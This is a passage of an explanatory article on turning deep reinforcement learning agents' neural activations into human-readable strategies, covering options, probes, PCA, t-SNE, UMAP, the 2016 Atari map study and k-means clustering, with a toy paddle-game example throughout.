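# Abstracting the neural activations of deep reinforcement learning agents into human-readable strategies

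## What an agent's activations are, and what counts as a strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent picks actions using a neural network, a chain of multiplications and additions whose weights come from training. These networks play video games, control simulated robots and solve puzzles, but their weights are unlabeled, and a person can learn very little about how the agent plays by reading them.

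Explainable reinforcement learning tries to describe such agents in terms people can follow. In one small part of the field, researchers record the numbers inside the network while the agent plays, group the moments when those numbers are alike, and give the groups names such as "digging a tunnel" or "defending the home base". It is hard to know how much such a name reflects the network, and how much it reflects the game on the screen or the expectations of the person who chose it. The agent's scores don't help much with this. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists questions that performance figures leave open, including when an agent makes a long-term decision and in what circumstances its policy might fail.

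### From observation to action

Take a game in which a ball falls and a paddle at the bottom has to catch it. The observation consists of two numbers: x₁, how far the ball is to the right of the paddle (negative if it is to the left), and x₂, the height of the ball, from 0 at the paddle to 1 at the top. The paddle can go left or right. Between input and action sit two hidden units, which together form a hidden layer. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds everything up with a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative:

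h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.4x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 0.3)

These outputs are the units' activations. Each action then receives a score:

left = −h₁ + 2h₂

right = 2h₁ + h₂

The weights are invented; a real agent would learn them in training. In one forward pass with the ball at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the first hidden unit outputs 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the second −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the layer's activation vector is (0.4, 0.2). The pass ends with scores of −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 for left and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 for right.

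The meaning of the scores depends on the training algorithm. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes the two common cases. In a deep Q-network (DQN), each score estimates the total reward to expect after taking that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score, which here is "right". Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead train the network to output action probabilities. The usual conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives "right" a probability of e¹/(e⁰ + e¹), or 73%. In both cases, the policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation.

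| Situation | Observation (x₁, x₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Scores (left, right) | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball to the right | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.0, 1.0 | 73% |
| Ball slightly further right | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1 | −0.3, 1.1 | 80% |
| Ball to the left | −0.6, 0.5 | 0.0, 1.4 | 2.8, 1.4 | 20% |
| High ball to the right | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.7 | 1.2, 1.1 | 48% |

An episode is one play of the game from start to end. Many agents also compute a value estimate, which is the reward they can expect from the present situation onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Formally, it is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If a catch worth one point is certain to come three steps from now and γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9² = 0.81.

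The toy network has no memory. Suppose its first hidden unit also received half of its own previous activation. If the first observation in the table came twice in a row, that unit would output 0.4 and then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability of going right would rise from 73% to 83% although the screen had not changed. Activations that a network carries from one time step to the next are its recurrent state. They make an agent harder to study because a researcher cannot feed it screens in random order. As *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the recordings have to be coherent stretches of play that the agent might actually experience.

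With memory, an agent's activations can also hold information that the current screen does not show. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent playing a puzzle whose rule is hidden from it. The agent's input includes the history of its own moves. The researchers froze the weights, let the agent play, and saved its hidden activations to analyse afterwards. With its weights frozen, the agent could not learn, so when it changed its behaviour after the game rejected a move, the network had to produce that change from the history.

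### Three things that go by the name of strategy

Some researchers use "strategy", or a similar word, for a group of similar situations. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduced the activations of a navigating agent's recurrent layer to two dimensions and sorted the points into four clusters. In well-trained agents, the clusters often matched distinct segments of the agent's path. The paper related this to the agent's "planning". Its quotation marks are appropriate, because such a cluster is a set of moments and doesn't specify a purpose.

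More often a strategy means behaviour that extends over time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave this idea its standard formal version, the option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I is the starting set, the game states in which the option may begin.
- π is the sub-policy, which gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
- β is the stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

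Their example is opening a door. The option can begin only where there is a door, its sub-policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends once the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. In the paddle game, "get under the ball" would be an option that can start whenever the ball is off to one side, moves the paddle towards the ball, and stops with probability 1 as soon as the paddle is underneath.

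The definition is useful because an observer who applies it must specify details that a name leaves out, such as what ends the tunnel-digging and whether it could have begun earlier. A cluster of similar moments gives at best something like an option's starting set. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents contain no options. They choose one action at a time, and an observer who says the agent is "getting under the ball" is fitting an option to those actions.

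Sutton and colleagues note that when an agent follows options lasting several steps, its next action depends on which option is running as well as on the current state. A network without memory can therefore behave this way only to the extent that the current option can be inferred from the observation. A recurrent network can store the current option in its hidden state, so that is one place to look for a strategy.

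In the most demanding sense, a strategy is a goal or plan that the agent represents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a recurrent network that had no built-in model of its environment's rules. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Earlier work had found that networks of this design play better with extra time to compute, which could be a sign of planning but might have another cause. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence.

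To find the plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from activations. For each square of the board, the probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Probes trained on the activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the activations contain information about the network's future moves that an equally simple classifier does not extract from the board. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists of examples in which the decoded route runs into an obstacle and then changes.

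A network can have a strategy in one of these senses but not another. The toy network chases the ball most of the time, which an observer could fairly call a strategy, but its two hidden units hold no sequence of future moves. It is clearer to call the region a cluster, to keep "strategy" for a named pattern of behaviour that extends over time and serves an identifiable purpose in the game, and to speak of a plan only where there is evidence that the agent represents one.

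### Clustering activations and clustering behaviour

An analyst can find strategies from an agent's behavior alone, without examining its activations. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies simulated foragers that look for food and avoid predators, and sorts their movements into short-, mid- and long-range navigation. Short-range movement was associated with food and eating, and mid-range movement often with predators. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) clusters the sequence of states a simulated running robot passes through, with a constraint that favours putting consecutive states in the same cluster. The clusters divide the robot's movement into phases. The paper suggests that the policy itself may have this phase structure. This is possible, but clustering states is not enough to establish it, because a legged robot that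 has to run will move in a cycle under many different controllers.

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) tests a behavioural method on agents that include an expert with hand-coded rules. The researchers grouped records of play from a game with ground units and an enemy command centre, then searched for logical formulas that held more often for the agent than for a random player. The formulas for the expert matched its rules well, so the method can recover a real strategy. But because it can do this for an agent that follows hand-written rules, sensible-looking strategies in its output are not evidence about the inside of a neural network.

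Clustering activations is a reasonable starting point for identifying strategies. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained an agent on Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley may have to rock back and forth to gain enough energy to climb out. They ran the agent from 100 starting states, recorded the 64 units of the second-to-last layer at every step, and clustered pieces of these trajectories into what they call behaviour modes, meaning consistent tactics in specific situations. The clusters came from the network's activations, but to interpret them, Remman and Lekkas had to draw them on a plot of the car's position and velocity in the game.

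In the table, the balls at 0.6 and 0.7 have similar activation vectors, but they are similar situations to begin with, and most choices of weights would keep them close. A cluster containing just those two could mislead, because it would reflect the game rather than anything the network had learned. The high ball's coordinates are much nearer to those of the ordinary ball on the right (a distance of 0.5) than to those of the ball on the left (1.3), but in activations the two distances are 0.54 and 0.73. The hidden layer has shifted the high ball towards the situation in which the paddle goes left, which clustering the observations would not reveal. The network also favours moving left for the high ball, which is a mistake.

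Even so, similarity between activation vectors does not show how the rest of the network uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that, for neural networks in general, feature analysis describes activation vectors in isolation, whereas behaviour arises from components that interact across layers.

### A small corner of the field

Very few researchers work this way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews 238 papers squarely within the field. Only five of them, about 2%, take this approach. Three visualise a network's internal representation of game situations, beginning with the Atari maps of 2016, and two turn recurrent policies into small state machines. Remman and Lekkas's study is not among them, since all three visualisation papers concern DQNs on Atari games. The survey's selection stops at 2024, so the true number is somewhat higher,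 but still small. Few works explain behaviour over time either. Only 13 explain a sequence of play, compared with 176 that explain a policy as a whole and 90 that explain single actions.

In an earlier survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Milani, Topin and colleagues similarly call explanations of long-term behaviour "less-studied but important". Of the 49 papers in their sample, three extract clusters or abstract states and three convert recurrent networks into simpler machines. Cheng and colleagues cover the 2016 work in two sentences, and add that its clusters may mean nothing to users without a background in machine learning.

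### Four standards for a named strategy

A named strategy is more credible if people can understand it, it is faithful to the agent, it recurs when someone repeats the analysis, and interventions confirm it. Most of these criteria appear in the surveys, though not as a single list.

Whether people can understand an explanation has to be tested with people, and few papers do this. Saulières counts user studies in 55 of the 238 papers he surveyed, and Milani and colleagues in 12 of their 49. Asking people whether they like an explanation is not enough. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a study that gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree representing a simplified Ms. Pac-Man policy and asked them to work out which action the tree would choose. This is a proper test of whether people can use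 the tree, but it doesn't show whether the tree matches the network. Milani and colleagues warn of rationalisations, which are plausible explanations that raise trust but aren't based on how the agent decides.

Fidelity is how often the simplified description predicts or reproduces what the original policy does. The SILVER study defines it as the share of tested states in which both choose the same action. In the first three situations in the table, the rule "go towards the ball" agrees with the toy network's preferred action every time, so its fidelity is 100%. Adding the high ball lowers it to 75%. Because fidelity depends on which states the analyst tests, a percentage means little without a description of those states.

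Other researchers define fidelity differently. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as a distance between two policies. Cheng and colleagues describe tests that remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent then plays. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, takes high fidelity to mean that an explanation mirrors the true logic of the agent's decisions. Matching the agent's actions isn't enough to show this. Milani and colleagues explain why, using state machines extracted from recurrent networks. The agent acts as if it followed the machine, but does not work that way internally.

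Recurrence means finding the same strategies again after changing the random seed, the settings or the reduction method, or after retraining the agent from scratch. Remman and Lekkas found 17 clusters when they clustered the 64 activations directly, but 42 when they first reduced the same data to 13 dimensions. Many of the boundaries between the 17 clusters remained among the 42, so the outcome isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that the agent has either 17 or 42 behaviour modes. The stability measure in *XRL-Bench* tests only whether an explanation holds up under small changes to the input.

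An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to test whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. In the toy network, setting h₁ to zero for the first observation changes the scores to 0.4 for left and 0.2 for right, which flips the preferred action. Bush and colleagues intervened on a Sokoban agent by adding vectors taken from their probes to make it follow a longer route than it would normally choose. Depending on the layer, the agent took the longer route in 90 to 99% of levels, compared with 28 to 34% with random vectors of similar size. Rerouting a box succeeded less often, in 56 to 81% of levels, compared with 4 to 32% with random vectors.

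## Recording the activations and drawing them as a map

Recording an agent's activations produces a table with one row for each moment of play and one column for each unit. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor established this line of work in *Graying the black box* (2016). They recorded 120,000 game states from DQNs playing Atari games, with 512 activations for each. This produced about 61 million numbers, too many to read, so they drew the table as a map in which each point is a moment of play and moments with similar activations lie close together. They then looked for strategies on the map. The strategies they could find depended on how they recorded the activations and drew the map.

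### Choices in recording

The 512 activations come from the network's last hidden layer. This layer is a common choice because a DQN computes its action scores as weighted sums of these activations, so anything that influences the action has to pass through them. However, a map gives every unit equal weight, even though some units affect the decision more than others. In the toy paddle network, the score for right minus the score for left is 3h₁ − h₂. A change of 0.1 in h₁ therefore affects the decision three times as much as the same change in h₂, although both move the activation vector equally far.

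Other researchers record more than one layer. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of attacks on trained agents, joined the activations of two 64-unit layers in the attacked agent's network into one vector of 128 numbers. This keeps information that the later layer might have discarded. But if one layer has much larger activations than the other, it will dominate the distances between vectors unless the researcher rescales the activations.

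Training keeps changing the weights, so each saved copy of an agent, or **checkpoint**, is a different network. Unit 17 in one training run has no particular relation to unit 17 in another. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), which presents software for comparing trained Atari agents, therefore notes that a map of one agent's activations doesn't extend in any obvious way to comparisons between agents. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, warn that groupings become chaotic when a policy is far from optimal. Late checkpoints give tidier maps, but an agent that plays badly is often the one that needs explaining.

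An agent that always takes its preferred action encounters a narrow range of situations. In a game with no randomness, it would play the same episode every time. Many researchers therefore record activations under an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the preferred action otherwise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (2016), a follow-up to the Atari study, used this method. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.2 to cover more states.

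With a 20% chance of a random draw at each step, only about 11% of ten-step stretches (0.8¹⁰) contain no random draw, so a cluster in such a recording might consist largely of moments when the agent is recovering from a move it didn't choose. A researcher who logs which actions were random can check for this. If the network has memory, the random moves also affect its recurrent state for some time afterwards.

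Interpreting a point on the map requires knowing what was happening in the game at that moment. Zahavy and colleagues logged the score estimates, reward, action and time for each state, and wrote code to extract game variables from the screen. For Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, these variables were the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's direction, the number of missing bricks, and whether there was a tunnel through the wall, which they approximated as at least one column without bricks.

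Zahavy and colleagues found variables like their tunnel detector for Breakout very useful but laborious to make. The variables also limit which strategies an analyst can find. Zahavy and colleagues describe tunnel-digging as a good way to play Breakout and built a detector for it, so it isn't surprising that they could see it on the map. They would have had much more trouble noticing if the agent had relied on a regularity that no one thought to log.

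### Why consecutive frames are not independent

A recording of 120,000 frames contains much less information than 120,000 independent observations, because in most games one frame nearly determines the next. A ball might move a few pixels while everything else stays where it was. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* points out that standard clustering algorithms assume independent samples, which an agent's recordings are not.

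Suppose the correlation between a unit's activations in neighbouring frames is ρ, and that it decays geometrically as the frames get further apart. Then, by a textbook formula, n frames determine the unit's average activation about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent frames would. With ρ = 0.99, 120,000 frames give the same precision as about 600 independent ones.

A frame's nearest neighbours on the map are often the frames just before and after it, so a compact island of points may be one long stretch of a single episode rather than a recurring tactic. Colouring the points by episode number reveals this, and a strategy worth naming should include points from many episodes. Keeping only every tenth or twentieth frame also helps, as does holding back whole episodes for checking. Holding back random frames is useless because almost every one has a near-copy in the rest of the data.

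Zhang and colleagues ran 64 copies of a game in parallel for 500 steps and saved each state with probability 0.8, which gave them nearly 25,000 states. Skipping a fifth of the states barely reduces the dependence among them, because consecutive saved states from the same copy are still only 1.25 steps apart on average. The parallel copies reduce it more, since each plays its own episodes.

### Principal component analysis

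Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activation vectors vary most and drops the rest. The toy network's four activation vectors can illustrate this: (0.4, 0.2) for the ball to the right, (0.5, 0.1) for the ball slightly further right, (0.0, 1.4) for the ball to the left, and (0.2, 0.7) for the high ball.

1. Subtract the average vector, here (0.275, 0.6), so that the points centre on zero.
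2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. Here h₁ tends to be low when h₂ is high.
3. Find the direction along which the points spread out most. This is the first principal component, and mathematically it is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue. In the example it is about (−0.35, 0.94). Each further component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already found.
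4. Keep the first few components and describe each point by its position along them.

The four situations end up at −0.42, −0.55, 0.85 and 0.12, in the same order as their probabilities of going right. One number per situation keeps 99.7% of the variance here, though real activations rarely compress this well.

Zahavy and colleagues had a large data set, so they used PCA to reduce the 512 activations for each state to 50 numbers before drawing the map. This step is standard. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) first reduced their data to 30 dimensions, which makes distances faster to calculate and removes some noise without badly distorting the distances.

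PCA can discard a signal that matters a great deal to the agent, because it ranks directions by variance and the signal may vary very little, for instance if it appears in only one frame out of a thousand. Remman and Lekkas's Mountain Car study shows that reducing the data first can change the clusters.

PCA can also draw the map if the analyst keeps only two components. But it is a linear method and mainly keeps dissimilar points far apart. When the data lie on a curved surface, points that are far apart along the surface can end up on top of each other in the map. Most maps of agents' activations therefore come from methods that focus on keeping near neighbours close together.

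### t-SNE

The most common of these methods is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced. It turns the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points on a page so that the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

It begins in the original space. For each point xᵢ, t-SNE imagines a bell curve of width σᵢ centred on the point, and calculates the probability that xᵢ would pick each other point xⱼ as its neighbour:

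p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

In the toy network, the vector for the ball to the right has squared distances of 0.02, 0.29 and 1.6 to the other three vectors. With 2σᵢ² = 0.2, the formula gives a probability of 79% for the ball slightly further right, 21% for the high ball and 0.03% for the ball to the left.

The analyst chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width at each point that produces it. The perplexity of a point is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of its neighbour probabilities in bits. It is a smooth count of the point's neighbours. If a point gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30. In the example the perplexity is about 1.7, because the point has one close neighbour and a second with a lower probability. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical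 values.

The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that each pair has one probability pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. On the page, where the points have positions yᵢ, it uses a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is the Student t-distribution, which gives the method its "t", and it falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. The method uses it because a page has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far from each other, but on a page only three can. The slower curve lets moderately distant points move much further apart on the page, which leaves gaps between groups that would otherwise be crushed together in the middle.

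Finally, t-SNE scatters the points randomly near the centre of the page and moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the page's probabilities match the original ones:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Pairs that are too far apart attract each other, and pairs that are too close repel. The t-SNE objective puts much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on where everything else goes. Two neighbours placed far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, add 0.46 to the total (using natural logarithms). Two distant points placed close together, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, add −0.005, and the only penalty is that less probability remains for the other pairs.

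The original t-SNE algorithm compares every pair of points, which makes it impractical for much more than 10,000 points. The Atari recording has about 7 billion pairs, so Zahavy and colleagues used the Barnes-Hut version, which van der Maaten (2014) developed in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*. This version approximates the forces between points, and its running time for n points grows roughly in proportion to n log n rather than n².

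### UMAP

Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) is a newer method with the same general purpose. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive it from topology in *UMAP*, but in practice the algorithm links neighbouring points into a network and then draws that network on a page.

For each point, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours, where the analyst chooses k. It links the point to each of them with a weight:

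w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d is the distance between the two points and ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the point's weights add up to log₂ k. Since xⱼ can be among the nearest neighbours of xᵢ without the reverse being true, each pair can have two weights, a and b, which UMAP combines into a + b − ab. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.7.

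To draw the map, UMAP pulls linked points together in proportion to the weights of their links and pushes each point away from a random sample of others. This approximately minimises a cross-entropy between the links in the data and the closeness of points on the page. Unlike t-SNE's objective, this one explicitly penalises putting unlinked points close together. UMAP usually calculates its starting layout from the links, which makes the result more stable than a random start would. McInnes and colleagues are rightly cautious in saying that UMAP "arguably" preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE.

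The choice of k has a large effect on the map. A small k shows fine detail but tends to break the map into many pieces. A second setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly points can pack together, and McInnes and colleagues regard it as essentially a matter of appearance. They also warn that a small k can produce structure that comes only from sampling noise, as happened when they ran UMAP on points drawn evenly at random from a cube, which contain no groups.

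| Method | What it tries to keep | Main setting | What the picture cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Large distances, along the directions of greatest variance | Number of components | Whether overlapping points differ in a direction it dropped |
| t-SNE | Which points are close neighbours | Perplexity | How far apart, how varied or how dense the groups are |
| UMAP | Links between close neighbours | Number of neighbours k | How dense the groups are, or exactly how far apart |

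### What a map leaves out, and how to check it

Neighbouring islands on a t-SNE map do not necessarily represent related strategies. Once two groups are far enough apart that their points have almost no chance of picking each other as neighbours, the objective barely changes between twice that distance and ten times it. Some of the empty space between islands also comes from the procedure, because van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 steps to make groups tight and widely separated.

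The size of an island is no more reliable. Because each point has its own σᵢ, t-SNE adjusts to the local density. If a well-separated group of activation vectors were stretched to ten times its width, every σᵢ in it would also grow tenfold, so the neighbour probabilities would stay the same and the group would look no different on the map. A large island generally means that the recording has many frames of that kind, perhaps only because the agent got stuck there. UMAP also discards density, since it rescales the distances around each point as if the data were evenly spread. Some variants try to preserve it, including densMAP, which *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes.

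The simplest check is to redraw the map with a different random seed. Zhang and colleagues did this for an agent that plays a platform game, and the arrangement of the points changed a great deal. It changed drastically when they left out half of the states. Van der Maaten and Hinton report that the quality of their maps varied little from run to run. These results are compatible because two maps can match the neighbour probabilities equally well and still put the clusters in different places. Comparing positions is therefore pointless. An analyst should instead mark the points of a supposed strategy on one map and check whether they stay together on the others.

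The second check is to vary the perplexity. A group that appears at 10, 30 and 100 is more credible than one that appears only at 30. *Adversarial Policies* tried eight values from 5 to 1,000 and chose 250 because, by eye, it gave the clearest picture with a moderate number of distinct clusters. This is a reasonable way to choose an illustration, and van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in picking the best of several maps, since the purpose is to see structure in the data at hand. Citing the distinct clusters as evidence that the agent has distinct strategies is a problem, however, because the map was chosen for having them.

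The analyst can also test a supposed strategy without using the map. For each point in the strategy, they find the nearest neighbours among the original 512-dimensional vectors, leaving out frames from the same episode, and count how many belong to the same strategy. If the share is no higher than the strategy's share of the whole recording, the group is an artifact of the map.

### The Atari study of 2016

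Zahavy and colleagues describe their method in five steps. They trained a DQN, recorded it while it played, ran t-SNE on the activations, displayed the result and analyzed it manually.

The researchers built a viewer for this. Clicking on a point brought up the game screen at that moment, together with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate. They could also use buttons to move forwards and backwards through the episode, and colour the points by value estimate, time or any of their game variables. They also made three-dimensional maps with arrows from each moment to the next. When a group of points had a clear entrance and a clear exit, they called it an option, as Sutton and colleagues had defined the term. People drew the group boundaries and decided what the groups meant.

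A good Breakout player opens a tunnel at one side of the wall and sends the ball through it. The ball then bounces above the bricks and destroys many of them with little risk of getting past the paddle. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. In one, the ball was heading towards the tunnel; in another, it was on the right side of the screen; and in the third, it was bouncing back after hitting bricks. The value estimate rose as fewer bricks remained in the way and peaked when the tunnel opened. The agent stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was complete, then moved to others in which the ball was above or below the wall. On the three-dimensional map, all of these transitions passed through a single point.

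This fits the definition of an option well, and the stopping rule is unusually clear, partly because of the game's rules. Bricks do not grow back within a screen, so any player who opens a tunnel, even by accident, moves from "no tunnel" to "tunnel" exactly once and can't return. The agent's steady preference for the left side and the rising value estimate are better evidence, since neither follows from the rules. They show that the agent regularly produces tunnels and that its network predicts more reward as a tunnel nears completion, but not that it represents the tunnel as a goal.

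One Breakout cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the program that runs the game, which occasionally let the ball through the wall when the tunnel was not completely open. The network assigned these moments the same high values as the moments after a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation reflects how the game behaves and not only what the screen looks like. Colouring the map by time also exposed a weakness. When only a few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern and hitting no bricks.

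In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. Surfacing refills the oxygen, but the player loses a life if there is no diver on board. The big rewards come from surfacing with six divers. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts.

The map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had collected a diver. After picking up a diver, the agent moved into a series of clusters that Zahavy and colleagues identified as a refuelling option. It went on shooting as usual until its oxygen was critically low, then rose to the surface and refilled. The agent could enter the sequence at two places, depending on how much oxygen it had when it collected the diver, but could leave it at only one. Without a diver, the agent rose as its oxygen ran down and stayed just below the surface, still shooting.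 The option wasn't perfect, because in a separate refuelling cluster the agent surfaced before it had used up its oxygen.

Refuelling is a more persuasive strategy than tunnel-digging in one respect, because at the same low oxygen level the agent behaves differently depending on whether a diver is on board. The game's rules do not force this behaviour, so the agent had to learn it.

Zahavy and colleagues inferred from example screens that the agent had not learned what divers are for and sometimes treated them as enemies. In one screen, the saliency map highlighted a diver and the agent was shooting at it; in another, the diver was not highlighted. A few screens are weak evidence, since a submarine that fires constantly will sometimes fire at a diver. The value estimates are more convincing. They followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies but did not rise when a diver was available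 or on board, and the agent never collected more than two divers. The reward structure probably explains this. Shooting earns a reward immediately, while divers earn one only once there are six, and DQN training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which removes most of the bonus.

In the version of Pacman used here, two ghosts chase the agent through a maze while it collects small bricks, with a more valuable bonus brick in each corner. The clusters differed mainly in the number of bricks left. The agent took the bonus bricks in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a location-based policy of collecting the bonus bricks while avoiding the ghosts. In one cluster, which they named "hiding", the agent stayed in the top-left corner away from the ghosts.

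The evidence for the fixed order is a histogram of the times at which the agent collected each bonus brick, which can be made without the activations. The agent could also follow a fixed order without the network representing one. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in an extended version of the study, discuss the case of a deterministic environment and a nearly deterministic policy. Under those conditions, an agent that starts from the same place will follow much the same route each time and collect the bonus bricks in the same order. The map did add information about a box worth 100 points that occasionally appeared. The states in which the box was visible formed a cluster with low values, because clipping had reduced the 100 points to 1 and the network had learned to value the box accordingly.

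The study's main achievement was connecting an agent's activations to descriptions people can argue about, and exposing mistakes that the score alone would not have explained. Its main weakness is that the same people chose the variables, drew the boundaries and supplied the names, and they never changed an activation to see whether the behaviour changed. The group automated part of the procedure soon afterwards with *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), which turned such maps into models of the transitions between clusters.

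### Do neighbours on the map only look alike?

Atari games show nearly the same screen over and over. The maze in Pacman never changes, and the wall in Breakout starts every episode the same. Zhang and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell whether the network groups moments because they have the same meaning or because their pixels are similar. If a tunnel always appears on the left, the moments with a tunnel are the same as the moments with dark pixels on the left.

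Some of the clusters in the 2016 study support the objection. Seaquest had three clusters for the end of an episode: one in which the submarine appears in black and white, one in which drops replace it, and one in which it has disappeared. The agent can presumably do nothing useful in any of them, so the clusters differ in what the screen shows. The flickering of the oxygen bar distinguished two of the low-oxygen clusters. The first moments of an episode also formed their own groups, possibly because of how a DQN receives its input. The network takes in several recent frames at once, and at the start of an episode the program uses blank frames in place of the missing earlier ones.

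Other clusters are harder to explain by overall similarity between screens. In Seaquest, the map separated states with a diver on board the submarine from states without one, although the diver changes only a few pixels. In Breakout, screens in the bug cluster still showed an unfinished tunnel, but the network assigned them values similar to those of screens with a finished one. So the network does not simply group screens by how many pixels they share. Still, the ball's position above the wall is visible on the screen, and a network that responds strongly to a few useful pixels would produce the same cluster without representing anything about how the game works.

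The score display also makes the clusters harder to interpret. Saliency maps for several games showed that the score's digits affected the value estimate. In Breakout, the score rises with every brick destroyed, so a cluster of moments with few bricks left also has high scores, and researchers can't separate their effects from ordinary play alone. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that never sees the score pixels.

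An easier test is to run t-SNE on the raw screens, or on the activations of an untrained network with the same design, and look for the tunnel-digging group there. If the group appears, training did not create it. If it doesn't, the trained network may still have learned to pick out a particular patch of the screen. Separating appearance from meaning requires games in which the same situation can look different each time, so Zhang and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of games with algorithmically generated levels.

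## Sorting activations into clusters and choosing how many

Zahavy and colleagues drew the boundaries of their Atari clusters by hand. A clustering algorithm draws them by a fixed rule, so other researchers can repeat the procedure, and it can handle far more moments than a person could. The analyst still has to choose how to measure the distance between two moments and how many clusters to produce, and both choices can change the resulting strategies. Here the algorithms sort activation vectors, but they can also sort records of game events, as in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*.

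### K-means

K-means divides the recorded vectors into k clusters, each with a centre, and tries to keep every vector close to the centre of its own cluster. If xᵢ is the activation vector at moment i, and μⱼ is the centre of cluster Cⱼ, the quantity to minimise is the total squared error:

J = Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Cⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose k, and pick k of the recorded vectors as starting centres.
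2. Assign every vector to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution. This happens even with the four activation vectors of the toy paddle network, which are (0.4, 0.2) for the ball to the right, (0.5, 0.1) for the ball slightly further right, (0.0, 1.4) for the ball to the left and (0.2, 0.7) for the high ball.

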